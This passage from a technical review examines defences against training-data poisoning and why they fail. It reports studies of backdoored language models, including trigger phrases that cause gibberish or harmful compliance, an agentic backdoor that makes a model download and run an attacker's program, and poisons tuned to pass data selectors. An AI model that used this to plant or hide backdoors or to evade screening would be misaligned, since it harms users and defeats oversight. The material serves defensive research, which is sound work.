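|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD: ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones (AUC) | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after backdoor removal | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% | 30 of 1,000 |
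| I-BAU: attack success after backdoor removal | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% | 8 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net: accuracy despite wrong labels | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% | 20 of 100 |

(AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.)

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, summarise these results as showing that poisoning less than 1% of the clean set makes performance collapse, and the original paper's abstract says much the same. The table supports a weaker claim, because only I-BAU was tested below 1%. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%. Neural Cleanse was tested at 3%, and MW-Net at 20%, where it still did much better than no defence.

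MW-Net is the closest of the five to RONI, because it also judges training data by the model's results on held-out examples. It tolerated the most contamination, but the poisons in its clean set were random labelling errors. An attacker who chose the poisons to protect a particular attack could probably do more damage with fewer of them.

The remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose, Meta-Sift, looks for a clean subset inside the poisoned data. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisons, because the attacker has changed their labels, their contents or both. So the defender looks for the split of the data at which a model trained on one part does worst on the other. If *D* is the whole dataset, *B* the part used for training and *L* the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is on one example), the problem is

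$$\max_{B}\sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta_B, z), \qquad \theta_B = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

where *θ_B* is the model trained on *B*. The training part must contain most of the data, since otherwise the defender could get a high loss by training on the poisons and testing on the clean images.

Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. A small neural network sets each weight from the image's current loss. The defender trains five such systems, showing each one randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred versions of the images. The defender then averages the weights from the five systems and keeps the images with the highest averages in each class.

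On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them under all twelve attacks tested. The older defences worked about as well with sets chosen this way as with truly clean data. On a dataset of traffic signs, for instance, I-BAU cut the success rate of a standard backdoor attack from 97% to 11% when Meta-Sift chose its clean set, but only to just under 97% when the set was a random sample of the poisoned data.

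The researchers also attacked Meta-Sift with full knowledge of how it works, adding noise to the poisons to raise their weights. The 1,000 images it selected were still clean. But the method needs poisons to be a minority in every class, and the researchers tested it only on images. It can reliably pick out about 5% of a dataset, which they consider enough for most defences but too little to train a good model on.

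A set selected this way may be less suitable for RONI than for the defences in the table. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift favours consistent images that survive cropping and blurring. A validation set of easy, typical examples would be clean but poor at revealing harm to unusual inputs.

### How few verified examples are enough

Defences use clean sets of very different sizes. According to Han and colleagues, the frequency detector and MW-Net use 100 examples, and MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU use 1,000. De-Pois uses 20% of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%.

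Their own method, SAGE, needs 22 examples on CIFAR-10. Twenty are verified clean images, two from each class, and the other two are confirmed poisons. The defender first trains a network on a separate image collection to place similar images close together. Each remaining training image *i* then gets a poison score, which is a weighted average over the verified images *j*:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

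Here *s_ij* is the similarity between the two images, *g_j* is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and *τ* controls how much extra weight the nearest images get. The defender removes every image that scores 0.5 or more. Unlike RONI, SAGE doesn't measure an image's effect on the model, so a poison won't be missed just because its effect is small.

Against three targeted clean-label attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and reduced the attacks' success to 5% or less. It removed at most 2% of the training data, though a third to a half of that was clean. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. SAGE discarded more clean images, roughly 1,500 to 2,200, when the researchers drew its clean examples at random instead of evenly from each class.

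The figure of 22 does not include the work of finding the two poisons, which must come from the attack the defender is trying to stop. In these experiments 1% of the images were poisoned, so an inspector who caught every poison would need to examine about 200 random images to find two. An inspector who missed 86% of the poisons, as the professionals did with this type of attack, would need to examine about 1,400 and would wrongly flag many clean images. SAGE is therefore most practical after an incident, when investigators have already traced some of the poisons.

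SAGE also depends on its reference images being clean. It uses only two per class, so one mistake would corrupt half the references for that class. Han and colleagues did not test this case and list it as future work.

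## The cost of testing every point, and cheaper estimates

Clean comparison data solve only part of the defender's problem, because RONI also needs a lot of computing. With *k* pairs of training and validation sets, the defender trains *k* models on the base sets alone. Each of the *c* calibration points and *n* candidates then needs another *k* models:

$$\text{models trained} = k\,(n + c + 1)$$

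In the 2010 experiment, Barreno and colleagues screened 1,000 candidates using 50 calibration messages. They describe using three pairs of training and validation sets, which requires 3,153 filters per run. (Where they discuss the computation required, they mention five filters per message, which would make it 5,255.) Each filter trains on about 100 messages, so the program processes about 318,000 messages in training, compared with 1,000 for training one filter on all the candidates. It also labels 315,300 validation messages. They reported a hundredfold slowdown, using code that they had neither optimised nor run in parallel.

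Testing a candidate takes less computation with a spam filter like SpamBayes, which stores how many ham and spam emails contain each token. The defender can add a candidate by raising a few counts and remove it by lowering them. Each candidate then requires three one-message updates instead of training on 303 messages. The defender still has to classify 300 validation messages per candidate, so if classifying a message takes about as long as training on it, the total time falls by only about half.

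Neural networks have no such counts. Training adjusts all of a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in many small steps, and each step depends on the earlier ones. To find out exactly how one image affected the network, the defender has to retrain it without that image. Even then, two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different networks, and that difference may be larger than the effect of one image.

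The researchers who tried micro-models on breach and exploit prediction also considered RONI for an image classifier, but judged it prohibitive because they would have had to train more than 50,000 networks for each rejection threshold. At one minute per network, that would take 35 days per threshold. RONI also kept timing out on their breach predictor, and on their malware detector they could examine only the 97 successful attacks for which RONI finished.

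### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training point without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

Let *z₁, …, z_N* be the training points, and let *L(z, θ)* be the loss on point *z* of a model with parameters *θ*. Let *R(θ)* be the average loss over the training set and *V(θ)* the average loss over the validation set. Training finds the parameters *θ̂* that minimise *R*. The defender wants to know how *V* would change if a training point *z* had not been in the training set.

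1. Give *z* a little extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises *R(θ) + εL(z, θ)*. Since each point has weight 1/*N* in the average, setting *ε* = −1/*N* removes *z*.
2. The gradient of a function, written ∇, lists how fast the function rises as each parameter increases. At a minimum it is zero, so the new parameters *θ̂_ε* satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

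3. Write *Δ* for the change in parameters, *θ̂_ε − θ̂*. If *Δ* is small, ∇*R* at the new parameters is about ∇*R(θ̂)* + *HΔ*, where *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of *R* at *θ̂*. The term ∇*R(θ̂)* is zero because *θ̂* is a minimum. Ignoring products of small quantities leaves

$$H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

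4. Set *ε* = −1/*N* and multiply the change in parameters by the gradient of the validation loss:

$$V(\hat\theta_{-z}) - V(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla V(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here *θ̂₋z* stands for the parameters after training without *z*, and ⊤ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. A negative result means that removing *z* would lower the validation loss, so *z* is harmful.

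The Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training points constrain the model's parameters. Where the training loss is nearly flat, this constraint is weak, and a single point can change the parameters a lot.

The approximation can be close for a model with one parameter. Suppose the model predicts a single number, its loss is half the squared error, and it trains on 100 numbers with a mean of 5, one of which is 25. The best parameter is the mean, and *H* is 1. For a validation value of 4, the formula predicts that removing the 25 will change the validation loss by (1/100) × (5 − 4) × (5 − 25) = −0.20. Removing it and retraining lowers the mean to 4.80 and changes the validation loss by −0.18.

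Computing *H* and inverting it directly is infeasible for a large network, since a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoid this by approximating the product of *H*⁻¹ and ∇*V* once, using steps that each take about as long as computing a gradient. The defender then needs only one gradient and one multiplication per training point. Scoring the whole training set takes time roughly proportional to the number of points times the number of parameters, similar to a few passes through the data.

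The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can meet these conditions. Koh and Liang's estimates for a logistic regression model trained to recognise handwritten digits closely matched the results of removing points and retraining. Deep networks don't meet the conditions, but Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential points of an image network that had not finished training. That network had only 2,616 parameters.

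According to *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024), influence functions may become fragile in sufficiently deep models. The paper instead proposes training on the example and measuring how the outputs change. This is close to what RONI does, and it again requires training for each example tested.

The formula also measures something different from RONI. It estimates the effect of removing the point from the full training set, where one point usually has much less effect than in RONI's small base sets. Removing one of several poisons that duplicate one another has even less effect, because the others still do the damage.

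### Gradient similarity

Leaving out the Hessian gives a cheaper score, the product of two gradients. If the model takes one small training step of size *η* on point *z*, its parameters change by −*η*∇*L(z, θ)*, and the validation loss changes by about

$$V(\theta - \eta\nabla L(z,\theta)) - V(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

A positive product means that learning from *z* also reduces the validation loss, while a negative one means that *z* and the validation set would move the parameters in opposite directions.

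The defender needs one gradient for each training point and one for the validation set. The result describes a single step from the current parameters, so it can change during training and doesn't show what the final model will be like.

Koh and Liang showed that leaving out the Hessian can make harmful training points look helpful. In a classifier that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 scored as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7 when the Hessian was left out, although many were actually harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is non-negative, and without the Hessian the sign of the score depends only on whether their labels match.

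Researchers use the same kind of score to choose training data for language models. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) warns that gradients can produce "spurious influence". Its method, BIDS, adds examples in steps to balance quality and diversity, instead of simply keeping the highest-scoring ones.

### Data Shapley

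Another way to deal with duplicated poisons is to measure a point's effect in training sets of many sizes. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. In data valuation the members are training points, and the earnings *U(S)* are the performance of a model trained on the subset *S*. If *D* is the full set of *N* points, the value of point *i* is

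$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal impact of *i* when added to *S*. The other factors weight every subset size equally, so the value is an average of this impact over training sets of all sizes.

Suppose a training set contains two identical poisons. Either one alone lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, and having both does no further damage. Removing one from the full set changes nothing, so its measured impact is zero. Its Shapley value is −5 points, because it does the full damage in the half of cases where the other is absent. But Shapley values divide the total loss among the poisons. If 100 interchangeable poisons together cause a 10-point loss, each has a value of only −0.1 points, which may be hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

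Computing the values exactly means training a model on every subset of the data, which is about 10¹⁵ models for 50 points. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best earlier approximation still needed slightly more than *N* model evaluations, up to a constant factor.

A much faster exact calculation exists for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by copying the label of the most similar training example. For one validation example, sort the training points from nearest to farthest. Let *cᵢ* be 1 if the *i*th nearest has the same label as the validation example and 0 if not. Counting an empty training set as a failure, the values follow from the farthest point inwards:

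$$\phi_N = \frac{c_N}{N}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{i}$$

If there are three training points and only the nearest has the wrong label, their values from farthest to nearest are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. The defender averages each training point's value over the validation set. Most of the computation is sorting, and the defender doesn't have to train any models.

These values are exact for a nearest-neighbour classifier but only a proxy for the values in a neural network. Koh and Liang found that the two kinds of value can differ. Some of the training images that most helped an image network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs that looked nothing like the fish. They measured similarity by raw pixels. Comparing the network's internal features instead would probably bring the two kinds of value closer, but it would still miss any effect that doesn't depend on similarity.

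### Models trained on random subsets

Lin and colleagues found that in deep networks, the measured impact of a training example depends heavily on the size of the training set. They poisoned CIFAR-10, trained networks on random subsets of it, and measured how strongly the networks favoured the wrong label for one test image. Removing up to half of the data at random made no difference, so any single image in the full set had almost no measurable effect. The attack started to work at a subset size somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data. A defender who measures impact at the wrong size will detect no effect, and the right size isn't known in advance.

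The method therefore covers a range of subset sizes. For each model, it picks an inclusion probability *p* at random from a list and includes each training point with that probability. After training many models, the defender can compare those trained with a given point to those trained without it. Every model provides evidence about every point, so the method needs far fewer models than RONI.

A regression makes all these comparisons together and estimates each point's average marginal effect, which is its marginal impact averaged over the random subsets. If *p* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this is the Shapley value. Lin and colleagues use LASSO, a form of regression that sets weakly supported effects to zero. If only *q* of the *N* points matter, the number of models needed grows like *q* log *N*. For 20 important points among 50,000, this is about 200 models times some constant,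 compared with 150,000 models for RONI with three pairs of sets.

The saving depends on only a few points having an effect. Lin and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for corrupted data, and they add a procedure to limit false discoveries. But if an attacker spreads the damage over thousands of poisons, *q* is large and each effect is small, so the defender needs more models, and LASSO may set the effects of real poisons to zero. A few hundred training runs are also too many for the largest language models.

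### Impact scores for language-model data

Most attempts to score training data for language models therefore use gradients. *TuCo* (2025) cites work that computed influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It adds that the theory behind influence functions doesn't directly cover models tuned by online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs.

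Of these methods, the closest to RONI is in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which looks for poisoned examples in training data for summarisation models. It averages each training example's influence over 1,000 clean validation documents, using a fast approximation called DataInf. For a model with 400 million parameters, this takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. The method ranks examples by the size of their influence, whether good or bad, and passes the top 20% to a second filter that examines their meaning. The score alone would be a poor basis for rejection, because if 5% of the data were poisoned, at least three-quarters of the examples in the top 20% would be clean.

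In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how well such scores find harmful examples. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with harmless examples. On Llama2, the 20 examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to about 90%, even when mixed with 230 harmless ones. For each harmful test prompt, they then ranked the training data by its estimated influence on the model's response.

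The table gives the results for Llama2. LiSSA is the approximation that Koh and Liang used. RepSim looks for training examples whose internal representations in the model resemble that of the test example, without estimating impact. The last row shows the results expected from random ranking.

| Method | Top example harmful, 20 of 40 | Share of top 20 harmful, 20 of 40 | Top example harmful, 20 of 250 | Share of top 20 harmful, 20 of 250 |
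|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 95% | 65% | 0.1% | 13% |
| LiSSA | 95% | 66% | 0.3% | 14% |
| DataInf | 93% | 59% | 7.3% | 14% |
| RepSim | 98% | 98% | 98% | 51% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 50% | 8% | 8% |

When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, the influence scores were hardly better than chance. A defender who deleted the 20 examples DataInf ranked highest would remove about 3 harmful and 17 harmless examples, leaving 17 harmful ones in the data. With RepSim, the defender would remove about 10 of each. The nearly 100% identification rate that Li and colleagues report for RepSim in all settings covers only the top-ranked example. On Mistral, 16% of RepSim's top 20 were harmful.

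They also tested backdoors, using outputs from triggered prompts as the test examples. With one trigger in the data, DataInf's coverage (the share of poisons it ranked near the top) was 76% on Llama2. With five different triggers it fell to 27%, while RepSim still reached 91%. In both experiments the researchers already had an example of the bad behaviour to trace back to the training data, which a defender who screens with ordinary validation data doesn't have.

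Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. One is that practical methods add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. In very large models this can make the inverse almost proportional to the identity matrix, which leaves little more than the plain gradient product. That would explain why the scores with and without the Hessian were often so similar. Another is that the gradients become unreliable when it is unclear whether training has reached a minimum.

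Their third explanation is that a change in parameters doesn't reliably indicate a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved Llama2's parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmful data did, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because distance doesn't measure direction. An influence function multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss, so two changes of equal size can have very different scores.

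Other researchers report better results. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses a different approximation of the Hessian to find and suppress toxic training examples in models with billions of parameters, and reports that influence functions outperform similarity methods. *Concept Influence* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. It found that attribution scores reliably identify examples whose removal changes this behaviour, and that scores based on concepts inside the model did better than classical influence functions. Simpler scores based on internal directions also worked well when the training and test topics were close, but sometimes failed entirely when they were far apart.

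Part of the disagreement may arise because Li and colleagues took their harmful training and test prompts from the same collection, which favours RepSim because it looks for similar examples. A poison that looks unlike the behaviour it causes would be a harder test.

### Attacks on the scores

A supplier who knows how a defender scores data can write poisons that score well. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and responses. Developers often score a large pool of examples and train only on those with the highest scores. The attacker writes several versions of each poison, scores them with a copy of the defender's selector and submits the highest-scoring version that still carries the harmful content.

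One of the selectors they attacked, LESS, ranks examples by estimated influence. The poisons taught the model to refuse harmless requests and made up 9–10% of the pool, and LESS kept the top 15% of that pool. The researchers measured enrichment, the share of poison in the selected data divided by its share in the pool. Adapting the poisons raised enrichment from 1.85 to 5.18 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.93 to 5.67 for Llama-3-8B.

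For Qwen, an enrichment of 5.18 means that LESS kept about 78% of the poisons but only 8 or 9% of the clean examples. About half of the selected training data was therefore poison, and the screening made the attack stronger. The model trained on this data refused 19% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for a model trained on the same number of randomly selected examples.

The attacker did not have to alter the model or the validation data, but needed a copy of the selector or at least some feedback on its scores. The attack's success varied widely with the selector and the type of poison. The most severe results in the study, including a refusal rate of 94%, came from a selector that scores difficulty instead of influence.

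Ren and colleagues' defence, CONCERT, keeps only examples that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly. It lowered enrichment from 3.59 to 0.67 for poisons containing false facts and from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code, while keeping 96% and 90%, respectively, of the valuable clean examples that the original selector had chosen. The attacks in these tests targeted selectors based on quality ratings, so the figures don't show how well CONCERT would protect an influence score. An attacker who knew both selectors fully and chose among prewritten poisons gained little, but the researchers did not test an attacker who wrote new poisons to satisfy both.

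Scoring points separately can also miss effects that appear only when they are together. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisons fixed and changed only which poisons they used. The backdoors' success ranged from 3% to 80%. They distinguish errors in estimating a point's own effect from errors caused by adding such effects together. For points *i* and *j*, the combined effect is

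$$a_i + a_j + b_{ij}$$

where *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are their separate effects and *b_ij* is their interaction. Two poisons may be redundant, so that together they do less than the sum of their effects, or complementary, so that they do more. A better influence estimate improves *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* but leaves out *b_ij*. A defender could therefore give two complementary poisons low scores even if both scores were exactly right.

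Even a perfect influence estimate can miss a poison, because the validation set enters the formula only through ∇*V*, the average of its examples' gradients. Suppose that one of 1,000 validation examples resembles the attacker's target. A poison that raises the loss on that example by 2 adds 0.002 to the average. If it also lowers the loss on each of the other 999 by 0.003, the average falls by about 0.001, and the defender scores the poison as helpful. If no validation example resembles the target, the damage doesn't enter the calculation.

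## Why targeted poisons leave validation accuracy unchanged

RONI counts correct labels instead of averaging gradients, but narrow damage barely changes its counts either. Suppose one kind of email makes up 1% of a user's mail, and an attack makes the filter misclassify half of it. Overall accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points. If the attacker used 100 poisons, each accounts for 0.005 points on average. One error in a validation set of 100 emails lowers accuracy by a full point, 200 times as much.

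More generally, suppose a group makes up a share *q* of all inputs. An attack with *m* poisons lowers accuracy by *d* points inside the group and by *c* points elsewhere, which is the collateral damage. The average impact of one poison on overall accuracy is then a loss of

$$\frac{q\,d + (1-q)\,c}{m}$$

In an indiscriminate attack, *q* is 1. The ten or so Usenet dictionary emails in the 2010 spam experiment cut the share of ham labelled correctly by 50 percentage points, or about 5 points per email. That is a thousand times the 0.005 points in the example above.

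RONI's small base training sets solve only part of this problem. One poison among 100 training emails might do as much damage to the group as 100 poisons do in a full inbox, which would remove the division by *m*. But the group still makes up only 1% of the validation set, so the expected loss is half an error per 100 emails, well within the range that ordinary mail causes. About 37% of randomly drawn 100-email validation sets would contain no member of the group.

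If the attacker cares about a single future input that is not in the validation set, the attack may not change validation accuracy at all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 such attacks on 100 photographs of planes. They used clean-label poisons, altering 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. On average, 79% of attempts made the network give the target photograph the attacker's chosen label. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so even if the target were among them, misclassifying it would lower test accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and that loss would be shared among 500 poisons.

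### RONI against focused attacks

The focused attacks on SpamBayes test this reasoning directly because each targets a single email. Barreno and colleagues ran RONI against the 35 focused attacks from their 2010 experiment. When the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, RONI removed 7% of the attack emails, only about twice the rate at which it mistakenly rejected ordinary spam. When the attacker knew every word, RONI removed 25%.

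The table shows how the filter labelled the targets, all of which were legitimate emails. Any target not labelled ham or spam was labelled unsure.

| Words guessed | Labelled ham, no RONI | Labelled ham, RONI | Labelled spam, no RONI | Labelled spam, RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
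| 100% | 0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

RONI rejected more of the emails sent by better-informed attackers, but those attackers still did more damage. Barreno and colleagues think it rejected more because these emails shared more words with other mail. A business email contains names that occur nowhere else, but also common words such as "meeting" and "attached". An attacker who copies all of these words raises the spam scores of the common ones too, so the filter classifies some of the ham in the validation set differently. An attacker who guesses only a few words does less of the damage that RONI can detect, but also has less effect on the target email.

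The attack can also still work after RONI removes some of its emails. For example, a word that occurs in one of 500 ham emails and in no spam has a score of 0.25. Ten attack emails containing the word raise its score to 0.87. If RONI removes three of them, the score is still 0.83.

Given that, RONI protected surprisingly many targets. If it had removed a quarter of the emails in every attack, nearly all the targets should still have scored as spam. Instead, when the attacker knew every word, about a fifth of them moved to ham, and the share marked unsure hardly changed. RONI probably removed nearly all the emails in some attacks and almost none in others. Emails that copy every word of the same target differ mainly in their headers, so they should all have about the same impact on the validation set. If this explanation is right, RONI protected the targets that resembled the user's other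 mail and did little for the rest.

### Poisoning one group of inputs

Subpopulation attacks do more harm than an attack on a single email, so a defender might expect them to be easier to detect. Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot see the victim's training data but has similar data from the same source.

1. Train a network on the similar data, and record its internal representation of each example.
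2. Sort the examples into 100 clusters according to these representations, and choose one cluster as the target group.
3. Take examples from that group, give them all the same wrong label, and add them to the victim's training data.

Unlike a backdoor, the attack works on inputs that nobody has altered.

The table gives results for large networks when the number of poisons equals the number of training examples in the group. Each row is an average over the five worst-hit groups. The last column is the group's share of the training data multiplied by its loss of accuracy, assuming the group is equally common in the test data.

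| Data | Group's share of training data | Points lost in the group | Points lost elsewhere | Group's effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.7% | 61.6 | 1.3 | 0.45 points |
| UTKFace portraits | 0.5% | 38.5 | 2.9 | 0.21 points |
| IMDB film reviews | 1.1% | 12.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 points |

On CIFAR-10, the network lost most of its accuracy on the target groups, but its overall accuracy fell by only about 1.7 points, mostly because of a small drop on all other inputs. The attack used roughly 180 poisons, so each lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.01 points on average. Some of the drop on other inputs may be ordinary variation between training runs. In a smaller film-review model, accuracy outside the target groups rose by 0.29 points after the attack.

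The attacker can also choose a group by recorded characteristics. In one such attack on a model that predicts income from census data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The researchers used two poisoned examples for every group member in the training data.

The 61.6-point figure is for the worst-hit groups, with an attacker who knew the victim's type of network. When the researchers formed the clusters with a different network, the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups lost about 16 points. A loss of that size is still serious for the people or objects in the group, but it changes overall accuracy even less than the larger loss does.

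Some groups are much easier to attack than others. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how many poisons it took to make a linear classifier misclassify half of a group, using stronger attacks than wrong labels alone. A group needed far fewer poisons if some model that got the group wrong had nearly the same loss on the clean data as the original model. A defender who tracks average validation loss is estimating this same difference in loss, so the groups that take the fewest poisons to attack tend to be those whose misclassification changes the defender's measurement least.

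### The impossibility argument

Jagielski and colleagues also argue that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can prevent a subpopulation attack. The assumptions are that

- the data consist of *k* groups that do not overlap,
- there are two possible labels, and the model gives every member of a group the same one, and
- the model chooses a group's label only from the training labels in that group, taking whichever label produces fewer errors.

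The attacker finds the group with the fewest training examples and adds copies of those examples with reversed labels, so the group contains equal numbers of both labels. Nothing in the data shows which half is genuine, because an honest dataset with the opposite labels, attacked in the same way, would look identical. By the theorem, the model's chance of keeping its original answers is below one half. One more poisoned example would give the attacker a majority in the group.

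The smallest of *k* groups has at most *n*/*k* of the *n* training examples, so the attacker never needs more than *n*/*k* poisons and usually needs far fewer. In a dataset of 1,000 examples whose rarest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisons suffice with more than 99% probability.

Real models fit these assumptions only partly. The argument covers nearest-neighbour classifiers and some other simple models, and some experimental evidence suggests that neural networks behave similarly. But a network can also learn about a group from examples outside it. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many poisons as genuine examples.

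The argument also excludes human knowledge, which matters for RONI. If someone has checked the validation labels and the set includes members of the attacked group, the defender has evidence about which half is genuine. Jagielski and colleagues mention a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a possible way around their result, provided the defender knows which groups an attacker might choose. A validation set drawn from the suspect data contains the same tie between the two halves, and one with no members of the group provides no evidence either way.

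They did not test RONI. They tested TRIM, which repeatedly leaves out the worst-fitting points; SEVER, which flags points with unusual gradients; and activation clustering and spectral signatures, which search a network's internal representations for poisons. Even with the exact number of poisons as an input, TRIM gave uneven results. In the portrait data, it reduced one group's loss from 48 points to zero, but another group's loss rose from 24 points to 26. Once the model fits the poisons within a group, the genuine examples fit worst, and TRIM removes those instead. In one portrait experiment, activation clustering found every poison, but it also discarded so much clean data that it removed a quarter of the training set, and the group's loss fell only from 22 points to 19.

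These results suggest that subpopulation attacks are hard to defend against in general. Nobody has reported running RONI on these attacks, so the argument that it would fail against them is based on the dilution calculation.

### Backdoors and clean accuracy

A rare group makes up at least some share of natural data, but a backdoor trigger may never appear in ordinary inputs. If the validation set doesn't contain the trigger, the defender never measures the planted behaviour, and adding more ordinary data does not help. The defender could then notice the poisons only through side effects on normal inputs, and recent experiments on language models have found hardly any.

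In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

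A second set of experiments further trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The table compares its accuracy on eight standard benchmarks with the clean model's.

| Benchmark | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.5% | 68.7% | +0.2 |
| LAMBADA | 68.8% | 69.1% | +0.3 |
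| LogiQA | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 75.8% | 75.6% | −0.2 |
| SciQ | 91.1% | 91.7% | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 |

The average difference is less than 0.05 points. A defender could not identify the backdoored model from these scores.

In one fine-tuning experiment, poisoned data appeared to improve a model's test scores. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 examples, 100 of which taught it to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. This poisoned model scored 75% on ARC-Easy, while the same chat model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poisons scored 50%. The poisoned model also did better on the other two capability tests. The researchers suggest it did better because its training data were more varied. They compared only one model of each kind, on 100 questions per test, so the size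 of the gap is uncertain, but a defender who judged the data by these scores would have preferred the poisoned set.

Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisons and hardly at all on the amount of clean data, which creates another difficulty for RONI. If the model needs to see a certain number of poisons before it learns the backdoor, using a small base training set to raise one poison's share does not help. A single poisoned document would probably have no measurable effect, even if the validation set contained the trigger. This is an inference from their results, because they did not test RONI and their smallest training sets had 1,000 examples.

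Further training on clean data weakened their backdoors, and fine-tuning meant to correct the behaviour nearly eliminated the one in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. That left open whether a backdoor planted at the start could survive the later training that turns a language model into a product.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that one can. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on web text, then used clean data to train them in three stages to operate a computer by typing commands. The poisons made up 0.1% of the web text. Many were ordinary-looking technical documents stating that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The trigger was a path containing a particular company's name, so it could appear during normal work on that company's machines.

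After all the clean training, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests that contained a trigger path. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, it did so for 10.5%. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of requests without a trigger. Before the clean training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. Hu and colleagues conclude that testing capability on clean inputs "gives no hint" of the backdoor.

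### Changing a model's opinions

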